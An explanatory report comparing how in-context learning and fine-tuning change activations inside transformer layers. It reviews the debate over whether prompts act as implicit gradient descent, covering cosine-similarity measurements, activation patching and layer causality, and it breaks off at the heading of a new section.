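# How information moves through transformer layers in in-context learning and in fine-tuning

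## Background: two ways to change what a model does

In-context learning and fine-tuning are two ways to adapt a pretrained language model to a task. With in-context learning, a user puts a few solved examples (demonstrations) in the prompt, and the model answers a new question in the same way while its weights stay fixed. With fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on such examples, which changes its weights, so the prompt no longer has to include them. Either method can turn the same general-purpose model into a sentiment classifier, for example. Researchers disagree about how similar the two methods are inside the model. Understanding that disagreement requires knowing what a layer does, which way information travels, and what the usual measurements can establish.

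### Inside a transformer

The models in this report are decoder-only transformers. A decoder-only transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every possible next token. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps two thousand numbers, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

No layer overwrites a vector. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result, so the vector at a given token position is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write one layer as two additions:

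h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l. The equations leave out some normalisation steps, which mostly rescale the vector. Expanding the equations gives the residual stream at any layer as the sum of the original token vectors and everything the layers so far have added, so researchers can ask how much one layer, or one part of a layer, contributed to an answer.

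The attention part consists of many heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from some token positions to others. Two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, turn the vectors at the current position and an earlier one into a matching score, and a softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to one. A third matrix, W_V, extracts what the head will copy, and a fourth, W_O, maps the weighted sum back into the residual stream at the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then applies the same function to each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinearity and projects the result back down. Because an MLP cannot read other positions, whatever the demonstrations contribute to an answer has to pass through attention heads.

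After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the prompt's final token (the answer position) into a score for each possible next token.

In this design, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. Layer 10 takes its input from layer 9, and nothing that layer 20 computes can alter layer 10 during the same pass. A head in a decoder-only model can draw only on its own position and earlier ones, so if a prompt ends with the question, the model processes the demonstrations without access to it. Together, these constraints mean that if layer 12 computes something at the position of a demonstration's label, the answer position can receive it at layer 13 at the earliest. Information from higher layers can return to lower ones only when the model produces a token, which enters the first layer as input at the next position. This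 can happen throughout a long answer but not within a one-token answer, which is one reason so many experiments use tasks with one-token answers.

### One task, learned two ways

SST2 is a standard collection of phrases from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) used it to adapt small open models through both in-context learning and fine-tuning, with the same examples for each. The template puts the phrase after "Text:" and ends with "Label:", and the model has to answer with a single token, 0 or 1. Given the phrase alone (the zero-shot condition), a pretrained model may well detect that it is positive, but the prompt doesn't indicate which digit means positive.

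For in-context learning, the prompt consists of several phrases with their labels, followed by the new phrase, called the query. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, define the method formally. Let x be the query, let C be the set of demonstrations (with or without a written instruction), and let y₁ to yₘ be the candidate answers. The model M assigns each candidate a score, and its prediction is the candidate with the highest one:

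ŷ = argmax over yⱼ of f_M(yⱼ, C, x)

M stays the same throughout. Only C changes from task to task, and once C leaves the prompt the adaptation is gone.

Fine-tuning removes C and changes M, so the finished model needs only the query. The developer runs the model on a labelled phrase and computes a loss, normally the cross-entropy, which for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The training program then calculates how to change each weight slightly to lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process over all the examples, often many times. Mishra and colleagues stopped training when the loss on held-out examples no longer fell, or after at most 50 passes through the data.

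Mishra and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, so that the model computes with W + BA in place of W. B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one, and their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, full training adjusts 4 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction adjusts 32,000. They applied rank-8 corrections to W_Q, W_K and W_O in the attention layers and left the MLP weights alone. The MLPs' outputs can still change because their inputs do, so a change in a layer's output is poor evidence that training altered that layer's weights.

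With four examples, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 85.4% accuracy on SST2 over five runs when the examples were in the prompt, and 65.2% when it was fine-tuned on them. The fine-tuned accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 11 percentage points. Four examples is very little for gradient-based training, so the gap doesn't establish a general ranking of the methods, but it does show that the same examples can have quite different effects when used in a prompt than when used for fine-tuning.

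### Up, across and back

People often describe both methods in terms of information "flowing" through the layers, but they use the word for several different things. Activations, the vectors a model computes while it runs, move from the first layer to the last. Attention heads also move information from earlier token positions to later ones. Both happen every time a model runs, whether or not it has been fine-tuned. During training, an error signal also travels from the last layer back to the first.

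The error signal starts at the loss, above the last layer. Suppose a weight matrix W turns an input vector u into an output z = Wu. The gradient for W, which determines how training changes W, is then δuᵀ, where δ measures how the loss would respond to a small change in z. (If W acts at several token positions, their gradients add up.) The vector u comes from below W, while δ comes from above and depends on the correct label and every layer between W and the output. A change to the weights of layer 5 therefore depends on what layers 6 and up currently do. The error signal also runs backwards along the connections that the attention heads make, from the answer position to earlier tokens.

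The backward flow happens only during training, while the training program computes the weights. A fine-tuned model answering a query runs forward only, exactly as a prompted one does. Describing in-context learning as bottom-up and fine-tuning as top-down is therefore misleading, because it compares how one model runs with how the other was trained. In a fine-tuned model, the activations at layer 10 differ from the base model's only because of weight changes in layers 1 to 10. Weight changes in higher layers do not affect them.

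Training and prompting differ mainly in which layers determine the change at a given layer. When training updates a low layer's weights, it uses a signal that has passed back through all the higher layers. The change a prompt causes at a layer depends only on the layers below that layer. This property, called layer causality, is important to the question of whether a prompt acts like a hidden training step. The contrast is limited, though, because in-context learning relies on pretrained weights, which were also set using a backward signal.

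### Measuring whether two changes are alike

A direct comparison begins with three runs on the same query: the base model with the query alone, the base model with demonstrations in front of it, and the fine-tuned model with the query alone. Subtracting the first run's activation from each of the others, at the same layer and at the answer position, gives two activation shifts:

Δ_prompt = h_base(demonstrations + query) − h_base(query)

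Δ_tuned = h_tuned(query) − h_base(query)

The usual measure of agreement between two vectors is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.2 would be very unlikely between random directions. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so two shifts can have a cosine of 1 even if one is ten times as large as the other.

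Comparing the shifts in activations can give a very different result from comparing the raw activations. Suppose the base activation is (10, 0, 0), the prompt moves it to (10, 1, 0) and fine-tuning moves it to (10, 0, 1). The raw activations have a cosine of 0.99, only because they share a starting point, while the shifts have a cosine of 0. Mishra and colleagues measured the cosine between raw attention-layer outputs, token by token. They caution that the unchanged base weights strongly influence this measure, so they also compared the trained LoRA matrices directly.

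Another family of measures compares patterns across many queries. The researcher takes, say, 100 reviews and computes how similar the model's activations are for every pair, which gives a 100-by-100 table. The researcher then makes the same table for the other model or condition and measures how well the two tables agree. A common version, centred kernel alignment (CKA), subtracts the averages from each table and then takes the cosine between the tables as if each were one long vector. These measures ignore rotations. If fine-tuning rotated every activation in the same way, the reviews would keep their arrangement relative to one another and CKA would stay at 1, so CKA can be high even when the cosine between individual activations before and after fine-tuning is low. Barez and colleagues add that recent studies have found claims of convergence between models to be fragile when they rest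 on similarity scores of this kind.

Neither family of measures shows what effect a shift has, because later layers may respond strongly to a few directions in the residual stream and hardly at all to the rest. Two nearly identical shifts could produce different answers if they differ in the small component that determines whether the model answers 0 or 1. Shifts with a cosine near zero could also lead to the same answer through different computations.

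### Reading information out, and putting it in

Probing tests whether a layer's activations contain particular information. A researcher collects activations from the layer, labels each with a property such as positive or negative sentiment, and trains a small classifier, usually linear, to predict the property from the activation. High accuracy means that the activations contain information about the property. Some of that accuracy may come from the classifier itself, so careful researchers train a second classifier on randomly assigned labels and report the difference between the two scores.

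Even a clean probing result doesn't show whether the model uses the information. As Barez and colleagues stress, an activation can carry information left over from an earlier step that no later layer uses. In the sentiment task, for example, a probe might recover "positive" from layer 8 of the base model with no demonstrations in the prompt, while the model still picks its digit more or less at random, regardless of the sentiment. One way to test for this is amnesic probing, which deletes the direction that the probe found and checks whether behaviour changes. If it does, the deleted information probably mattered, provided the deletion removed nothing else. If it doesn't, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

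Researchers have to intervene on a component to show that it causes a behaviour. The standard method is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) describes as two prompts and three forward passes. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", whose answer is Paris, and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", whose answer is Rome. The third pass repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer moves towards Paris, that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

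For in-context learning, one can save activations from a run with demonstrations and insert them into a zero-shot run. A common score is the fraction of the behaviour that the patch recovers:

recovery = (patched − zero-shot) / (with demonstrations − zero-shot)

Each term measures performance, such as the model's preference for the correct digit over the wrong one. If that preference is 0 without demonstrations, 4 with them and 3 after the patch, recovery is 0.75. The same procedure can move activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model.

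In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two directions of patching. Restoring a behaviour in a run that lacks it tests whether a component is sufficient, while breaking the behaviour in a run that has it tests whether the component is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If an answer needs both head A and head B, restoring A alone has no effect, but breaking either one ruins the answer. If either head is enough, restoring A works and breaking A appears harmless. Transformers do contain this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on backup heads, which become active when a researcher disables the usual ones. In one measurement, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so a test that removes a head can greatly understate its importance.

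Depth also makes patching results harder to interpret, because an activation copied from layer 25 includes whatever layers 1 to 24 contributed to it. A successful patch there shows that the information is present by layer 25, but not where the model computed it.

A patch also picks up only the difference between the two runs. A prompt with demonstrations differs from one without them in several ways, because demonstrations supply the format, the set of possible labels and the rule connecting reviews to labels. A researcher who wants to locate the rule alone would do better to compare correctly labelled demonstrations with the same demonstrations after their labels are swapped. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, different ways of corrupting the prompt and different performance measures could lead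 to different conclusions about which components matter, and that some corruptions seemed to push models into states they don't normally enter.

A researcher can also add a vector to an activation instead of overwriting it. If the vector is the shift that demonstrations cause, and adding it to a zero-shot run makes the model do the task, it is called a task vector. Success is stronger evidence than any cosine similarity or probe result, because the model's behaviour has changed. But the experiment alone can't rule out that the added vector produces the right answer through pathways the model doesn't ordinarily use.

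## Whether a prompt acts like a hidden training step

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that a prompt acts as a hidden training step. They argued that a model reading demonstrations computes something equivalent to a gradient update, then answers the query as if its weights had changed. They call this implicit fine-tuning and claim it happens in ordinary pretrained models doing text classification. They support this with some short algebra and a set of similarity measurements. The algebra is correct for a simplified kind of attention, but later work found serious problems with the measurements.

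### Attention written as a weight update

At each earlier position i, an attention head's W_K produces a vector called the key, kᵢ, and its W_V produces one called the value, vᵢ. At the current position, W_Q produces the query vector q, which is different from the query that the model has to answer. A standard head puts the match scores kᵢ·q through a softmax. Dai and colleagues remove the softmax and a scaling factor, which leaves what researchers call linear attention. The demonstrations then contribute the following to the head's output:

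Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q)

Every term contains q, so it can move outside the sum:

Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q = ΔW q, with ΔW = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

The matrix ΔW depends on the demonstrations but not on q. The query's own tokens contribute a second matrix W₀ in the same way, so the head computes (W₀ + ΔW)q, as if someone had added ΔW to its weights.

For example, take two demonstration tokens with keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0, 1) and values v₁ = 2 and v₂ = −1, and let q = (0.5, 0.5). Both keys have a dot product of 0.5 with q, so attention gives 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. Building the matrix first gives ΔW = 2(1, 0) − 1(0, 1) = (2, −1), and ΔW q = 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 again.

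Training changes a weight matrix by a sum of the same form. For one example, the matrix's gradient is δuᵀ, an error signal times an input. A gradient step over several examples therefore adds Σᵢ eᵢuᵢᵀ, where eᵢ is the error signal for example i multiplied by the negative learning rate. If values replace the scaled errors and keys replace the inputs, the two expressions are identical, so Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients".

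But having the same form doesn't make the values errors, because any set of keys and values gives a gradient step on some loss. For example, the loss −Σᵢ vᵢ·(Wkᵢ) has the gradient −Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ, so one step of size 1 produces exactly the ΔW above. This holds even for a network with random weights, and reducing such a loss need not improve the network's answers on any task. To show that a head is learning from the demonstrations, one would have to show that its values behave like errors on the task.

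Real models also use the softmax, which breaks the derivation in two ways. First, a softmax weight is the exponential of a match score divided by the sum of the exponentials over every position the head can attend to. The exponential is not linear in q, so q can no longer be factored out of the sum. If q doubles to (1, 1) in the example, linear attention doubles its output to 1. A softmax over the two tokens gives each a weight of one half before and after, so its output stays at 0.5, whereas a fixed matrix applied to q would double its output. Second, all the weights share a denominator, so adding demonstrations takes attention away from the query's own tokens. This changes those tokens' contribution as well as adding one from the demonstrations.

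One repair uses the fact that the exponential of a dot product is itself a dot product between two transformed, infinitely long vectors, so the same regrouping works in that larger space. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) uses a lemma of this kind to describe softmax attention as exactly one gradient step on a reference model. The denominator still depends on the query, though, so each query needs its own scaling factor. *Learning without training* (2025) instead rewrites a prompt's effect exactly as a change to a model's weights. That doesn't by itself mean the change resembles the one that training would make. The paper tested this separately, with tokens that held input-target pairs instead of text, and found that the prompt's implicit update closely aligned with the one from fine-tuning the MLP weights on the same examples.

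In the first layer, the query's tokens have the same activations with or without demonstrations, so W₀ is the zero-shot matrix. From the second layer up, those activations contain information from the demonstrations, so W₀ and q also differ from their zero-shot values.

### A small model held in the activations

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied a case in which the values really are errors. They worked with regression problems instead of text. Each token holds an input and its target, (xᵢ, yᵢ), and a small linear model W predicts y from x. For the usual squared-error loss over N examples, one gradient step with learning rate η is

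ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

They then wrote down attention weights that carry out this step. The key and query vectors pick out x, the values compute the error Wxᵢ − yᵢ, and the output projection multiplies by η/N. If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x is (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), so the targets act as values and the inputs as keys. The two tokens in the earlier example can serve as training data, with targets of 2 at (1, 0) and −1 at (0, 1). With η = 2, a single step from zero gives W = (2, −1), which fits both points, and the head's output of 0.5 is the fitted model's prediction at (0.5, 0.5).

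Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training would find such weights by training a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression tasks, most with 10 examples and 10 input dimensions. They compared the trained layer with one gradient step, at the best learning rate, on 10,000 further tasks. The two had the same loss and nearly the same predictions. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the hand-written ones, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer that worked equally well. The trained layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. That is better evidence of a shared algorithm than agreement on familiar inputs, where many different methods would do well.

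The match became looser as the models became more realistic. Trained models with two or five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They matched GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. When von Oswald and colleagues restored the softmax and the normalisation layers, the trained model still resembled the construction, but less closely, and only after slight changes to the architecture.

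In text, an example and its label occupy separate tokens, but the construction needs both in one token. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer model on sequences in which inputs and targets alternated. Its performance matched one gradient step, not two. Shortly before it reached that level, the first layer's output at each token became strongly dependent on the neighbouring token and stayed independent of the others. They interpret this to mean that the first layer copies information between neighbouring tokens to merge each input with its target, and the second layer takes the gradient step. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extended the theory to models that predict every next item in a sequence. It proved that one linear attention layer can hold a small model in its activations and take a gradient step on it at all positions in parallel.

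In all of this work, gradient descent updates a small model whose weights exist only as part of a computation on activations. Its gradient is one line of algebra, which a single layer can compute during the forward pass. Dai and colleagues instead claim that a prompt imitates a gradient step on the transformer's own weights, where each gradient depends on a long chain of layers. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) call this the strong correspondence and point out that results about small regression models don't support it, because the two kinds of gradient have little in common. They mention a construction that connects the two kinds of gradient, a transformer whose forward pass simulates the backward pass of a smaller transformer, but they know of no sign that real models do this.

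### Comparing prompts with real fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues tested the strong claim on two GPT-style models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They used six classification tasks. Three involved classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST2, MR and SST5, which has five grades of sentiment). The others involved separating subjective from objective sentences (Subj), sorting news by topic (AGNews) and judging whether one statement follows from another (CB). The prompts contained up to 32 demonstrations. To make fine-tuning resemble the prompt as closely as possible, they updated only W_K and W_V and took one step on each of the same examples, in the same order.

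The fine-tuning was very light. On SST2, it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 73.9%, while the prompt raised it to 92.7%. On SST5, none of the 36 learning rates in the original search improved on zero-shot accuracy, and a finer search found one that added 0.2 percentage points. The comparison of activations was therefore between two methods that had improved the model's accuracy by very different amounts.

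The first comparison measured how often the prompted model correctly answered the queries that fine-tuning had corrected, meaning those the zero-shot model got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right. It did so on 86% of them for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Much of that overlap could come from the prompted model being right on most queries. On SST2, the smaller model with prompting got 91.8% of the corrected queries right, slightly below its accuracy on all queries. High overall accuracy is a weaker explanation on CB, where the overlap was 87.5% and overall accuracy was 57.1%, but CB had only 56 validation queries.

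They next measured whether the two methods shift activations in the same direction. At each layer, they calculated the cosine between the prompt's shift and the fine-tuning shift in the attention output at the answer position. The average was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger, while randomly generated shifts gave about zero. The prompted model's attention from the answer position to the query's own tokens was also more similar to the fine-tuned model's than to the base model's, with cosines of 0.442 and 0.338 for the smaller model and 0.434 and 0.355 for the larger.

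Dai and colleagues also tested whether both methods rank the training tokens in the same order of importance. The fine-tuned model has no demonstrations in its prompt to attend to, so they recorded query vectors for the training tokens and compared them with the query vector at the answer position. The rank correlation with the prompted model's attention was about 0.2, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

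Dai and colleagues also used the analogy to design a new attention mechanism. Some optimisers add momentum, a running average of past gradients, so the new mechanism adds a running average of past values to attention. In a 350-million-parameter model trained from scratch, this raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. The improvement is weak evidence for the theory, because the running average also makes the model favour recent tokens, a preference that Dai and colleagues note was already known to help language models.

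Even at face value, these scores show a weak resemblance. When two shifts have a cosine of 0.2, the component of one along the other accounts for only 4% of its squared length. But 0.2 is far above chance, and Dai and colleagues took this as evidence that the two methods work alike. Whether it supports that conclusion depends on what else could produce a score of 0.2.

### Random shifts and untrained models

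Deutch and colleagues found one other source in the metric itself. Dai and colleagues had scaled every activation to length 1 before subtracting, and this can make unrelated shifts look similar. Let z be the zero-shot activation, and let r and r′ be two random shifts at right angles to z and to each other, each with three times the squared length of z. By Pythagoras, z + r is twice as long as z. Scaling both to length 1 and subtracting gives

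(z + r)/(2|z|) − z/|z| = (r − z)/(2|z|)

The same steps with r′ give (r′ − z)/(2|z|). Both results contain −z because rescaling the longer vector also shrank the original activation within it. The dot product of r − z and r′ − z is |z|², and each has a squared length of 4|z|², so the cosine is 1/4, whereas it would be 0 without the rescaling.

A score of 0.25 is higher than both averages that Dai and colleagues reported. The example shows that a score of this size can occur without any agreement, but it assumes large shifts, so it doesn't prove that their scores were an artefact. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurement on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the six-task average was 0.187 with the scaling and 0.102 without it.

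They then ran the same comparison on models that had never been trained. In-context learning is an ability that models acquire in pretraining, so a network with random weights can't have it, and any similarity between its "prompted" and "fine-tuned" shifts must come from somewhere else. One version had entirely random weights. Another kept the pretrained token embeddings and normalisation settings but had random weights everywhere else. The attention-output similarities, without the scaling, were:

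| Model | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Pretrained embeddings, random layers | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Entirely random | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Averaged over the five datasets, the pretrained model scored 0.086 and the entirely random one 0.088. This result counts most against the strong claim. Deutch and colleagues don't explain where the shared component comes from. It may arise because both methods feed the same labels and template through the same matrices, which could push activations in related directions whether or not the model has learned anything.

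The results for attention patterns were less negative. The original test had compared raw attention scores, so a fine-tuned model could score as less similar by moving further from its starting point, even in the right direction. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in attention scores instead. On that measure, the pretrained model averaged 0.22 over the five datasets, against 0.15 for the random network and 0.10 for the one with pretrained embeddings. The gap was large on SST5 (0.31 against 0.05 and 0.03) and reversed on MR. So pretraining may produce some similarity in how in-context learning and fine-tuning change attention, even though none appears in the output of the attention layers.

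These metrics test whether every layer of the prompted model matches the same layer of the fine-tuned one. Deutch and colleagues acknowledge that a looser relationship, perhaps confined to certain layers, could exist without raising the scores. They also tested only one pretrained model.

### Layer causality

Deutch and colleagues also gave a structural reason to doubt the strong claim. They observed that with prompting, the change in a layer depends only on the layers below it, a property they call layer causality, and that fine-tuning doesn't have this property.

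A model with only two weights can show the difference. Let y = w₂·w₁·x, with x = 1, w₁ = 1 and a target of 4, and let the loss be ½(y − 4)². Backpropagation computes the gradient for w₁ as (y − 4)·w₂·x, which is the output error times the upper weight times the input.

If w₂ = 2, the output is 2, the error is −2 and the gradient for w₁ is −4. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises w₁. If w₂ = −2, the output is −2, the error is −6 and the gradient is +12, so training lowers w₁ by a step three times as large. The first layer's forward output, w₁x, is 1 in both cases, so nothing available at layer 1 during the forward pass determines whether training should raise or lower w₁.

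Suppose instead that the loss applies directly to the first layer's output, as ½(w₁x − 4)². The gradient for w₁ is then (1 − 4)·1 = −3, whatever w₂ is. A forward pass could imitate this kind of update because the update uses only information available at layer 1.

However, this argument is weakened by treating layer 1 as independent of w₂, because pretraining fitted all the layers together. If w₂ settled at −2 during pretraining, layer 1 could have learned to lower its output whenever the demonstrations imply a higher y. A prompt would then move layer 1's output in the same direction as backpropagation would, with no signal passing back from layer 2. In the two-layer model of von Oswald and colleagues, the first layer does prepare input for the second. It copies each target next to its input, which doesn't produce a prediction and is useful only because the second layer requires the pair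 in one place.

Layer causality therefore rules out lower-layer changes that respond to the upper layers during the forward pass, but it still allows changes that suit the upper layers. In principle, an experimenter could test this by altering the upper layers of a pretrained model and leaving the lower ones alone. The fine-tuning gradients at the lower layers would change, as they do when w₂ goes from −2 to 2, but the shift that a prompt causes there would stay exactly the same.

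The error term is another problem for the strong claim. The gradient at layer 1 includes y − 4, the model's final error on a particular demonstration, which can't be computed until the top layer has run. A lower layer would have to predict both that error and how it propagates back through every layer in between. Pretraining might produce a rough version of this, but an exact match with a gradient step on all the model's weights seems very unlikely.

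### Training each layer on its own loss

If dependence on upper layers separates fine-tuning from prompting, removing it should make fine-tuning look more like a prompt. Deutch and colleagues tried this with layer-causal gradient descent, which relies on an earlier finding that a language model's intermediate activations often already contain a reasonable guess at the next token. The procedure takes the activation after each attention layer, turns it into a prediction using the model's own final normalisation and output matrix, and computes the cross-entropy loss on that prediction. It then updates each layer's weights to reduce only that layer's loss, blocking the gradient from passing down to earlier layers and keeping the output matrix frozen. This update corresponds to the −3 in the two-weight example.

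The table gives averages over the six datasets, for the 1.3-billion-parameter model:

| Similarity to the prompted model | Ordinary gradient descent | Layer-causal gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attention output | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Change in attention map | 0.267 | 0.336 |
| Raw attention map | 0.435 | 0.283 |

The first two rows support the idea, with gains on every dataset except AGNews, where ordinary gradient descent scored higher on both measures. The gains also varied by layer. The layer-causal version had more similar attention-output changes at nearly every layer. Its attention-map changes were more similar over most of the lower half of the model but clearly less similar from layer 12 to layer 17.

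The third row shows the opposite result. The raw comparison penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, and the layer-causal version had much larger gradients on Subj, the only task for which Deutch and colleagues plotted them. A large step in a direction that is only partly right can leave a model further from the target than no step. That may have happened here, since Dai and colleagues had found that the untouched base model scored 0.338 on the raw measure, above the layer-causal version's 0.283.

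The larger gradients also make the first two rows harder to interpret. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of a shift at any one layer, but large changes in lower layers alter the input to every layer above, so their effects accumulate. Deutch and colleagues say they couldn't rule out this kind of side effect. They used the same learning rates for both methods without tuning them separately. The gains over untrained networks were modest for attention outputs, and on MR and Subj the network with pretrained embeddings and random layers scored slightly higher (0.24 against 0.21, and 0.20 against 0.18).

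A layer-by-layer update resembles a prompt somewhat more than ordinary fine-tuning does, as layer causality predicts. But a cosine similarity of 0.167 is small, and Deutch and colleagues describe their results as mixed.

### Order, sparsity and the model's outputs

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) dispute both versions of the gradient-descent account in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They distinguish the hypothesis that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent from the hypothesis that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. The regression constructions prove the first hypothesis for particular tasks. Most of the supporting experiments train a model on sequences of example pairs from the same family of tasks used to test it, whereas a language model trains on general text.

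"Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?" argues that the weights constructed by von Oswald and colleagues look nothing like those of real models. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the construction would need key and query matrices with more than 99.99% of their entries equal to zero, and LLaMA's weights are far less sparse. The construction also divides by the number of demonstrations, and it isn't clear how a model would obtain that number. In checkpoints of GPT-J, another open model, in-context accuracy on AGNews stayed fairly stable while the weights kept changing, so the ability doesn't depend on one exact setting of the weights.

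The sparsity argument is weaker than the percentage makes it seem. Von Oswald and colleagues note that their construction isn't unique, since only certain products of the matrices have to match. Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would also make the sparse matrices dense without changing the computation. LLaMA's dense weights are therefore compatible with an equivalent version of the construction, although they aren't evidence for one.

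Shen and colleagues also make a simpler argument, based on order. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. But reordering the demonstrations in a prompt often changes the model's answer, so the two procedures can't be equivalent. Deutch and colleagues reply that this applies only to full-batch training, and that Dai and colleagues had trained on one example at a time, which makes order matter. But Shen and colleagues had also tested two order-sensitive optimisers, SGD and Adam, on LLaMA-7B. Over 10 orderings of eight AGNews demonstrations, the prompted model's output probabilities varied considerably more than those of the fine-tuned models.

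Their last experiment directly compared the outputs of prompted and fine-tuned models. They prompted LLaMA-7B with one to eight demonstrations from four datasets, and fine-tuned it on the same examples for 200 passes. In some runs they trained the whole model, and in others only W_V in a single middle or deep layer, where earlier work suggested there might be an implicit small model. They counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two versions shared. Prompted and fine-tuned models shared fewer of these tokens than two prompted models given the same demonstrations in different orders.

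This does show a difference in behaviour, but the fine-tuned models performed poorly. On SST2, a task with two labels, fine-tuning reached 49% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 75%. Two fine-tuned versions with different learning rates and training lengths also had little in common with each other, so low overlap isn't specific to the comparison with prompting. Part of the disagreement between the studies may come from how intensively each group trained its models, since Dai and colleagues took one small step per example and found some similarity, while Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes and found little. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

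### Prompts that contain scores

More recently, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) defended a gradient-like account for a different kind of prompt in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*. They studied prompts that list several earlier outputs for one problem, each with a score, and ask the model for a better one. The natural comparison is with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that samples outputs, scores them, and changes the weights to make each output more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the average.

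Like von Oswald and colleagues, Kaneko and Baldwin begin with a construction. If the keys extract each example's score rᵢ and the values extract a vector yᵢ that represents its output, linear attention adds (η/N) Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ to the activation, which moves it most towards the highest-scoring outputs. With a softmax, each example's weight grows exponentially with its score. The match with REINFORCE is exact only for one layer of linear attention, with the average subtracted from the scores and a simplified output layer. Kaneko and Baldwin describe the general relationship as a structural analogy. The gradient is taken with respect to the final activation, so computing it requires only the output layer and no backward pass through the model. Layer causality therefore doesn't rule out this account, which is closer to the small-model version than to the strong one.

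The experiments used five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the rank correlation between an example's score and the increase in its log-probability ranged from 0.49 to 0.71 across the models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. Shuffling the scores reduced the correlation to about zero.

Shuffling the scores can't rule out a preference for recent text. The prompts listed examples from lowest score to highest, so the best one always came last. A preference for recent text would therefore raise that example's probability the most, and it wouldn't correlate with shuffled scores either. A prompt without scores is a better check, provided the examples stay in the same order. On DROP, the average correlation fell from 0.63 with decimal scores to 0.06 without scores, which suggests that the models use the scores.

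Interventions inside the models support this. In some attention heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, the match between query and key vectors is proportional to the score. Halving the output of these heads reduced the correlation between scores and probabilities by 31% to 42%, while halving randomly chosen heads reduced it by at most 4%. Erasing the activations at the score tokens had little effect in early layers and the largest effect near the layers where attention tracked the scores best, such as layer 25 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

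Kaneko and Baldwin also compared the prompt with an actual REINFORCE step on the same eight outputs. For each method, they recorded how much the log-probability of each output changed, then took the cosine between the two lists of changes. It was above 0.45 for every model and task. The average cosines for attention outputs in the earlier debate were much lower, but they compared activations with thousands of dimensions, layer by layer, while this one compares eight numbers at the model's output. Any process that makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely would tend to change those numbers in a similar way to REINFORCE. The result shows that the prompt and the training step have similar effects on a model's preferences, but not that they work by the same mechanism.

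Ordinary demonstrations raise the same difficulty. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports that in-context learning behaves like gradient-descent classifiers trained on the demonstrations, and also like nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new input the label of the most similar stored examples. The regression formula, Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), helps explain how both could be true. It is proportional to the prediction after one gradient step from zero, but it is also a vote in which each demonstration's label is weighted by how closely its input matches the query. On the second interpretation, the head looks up labels by similarity, and no part of the model needs to compute an error.

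## How demonstrations reach the answer

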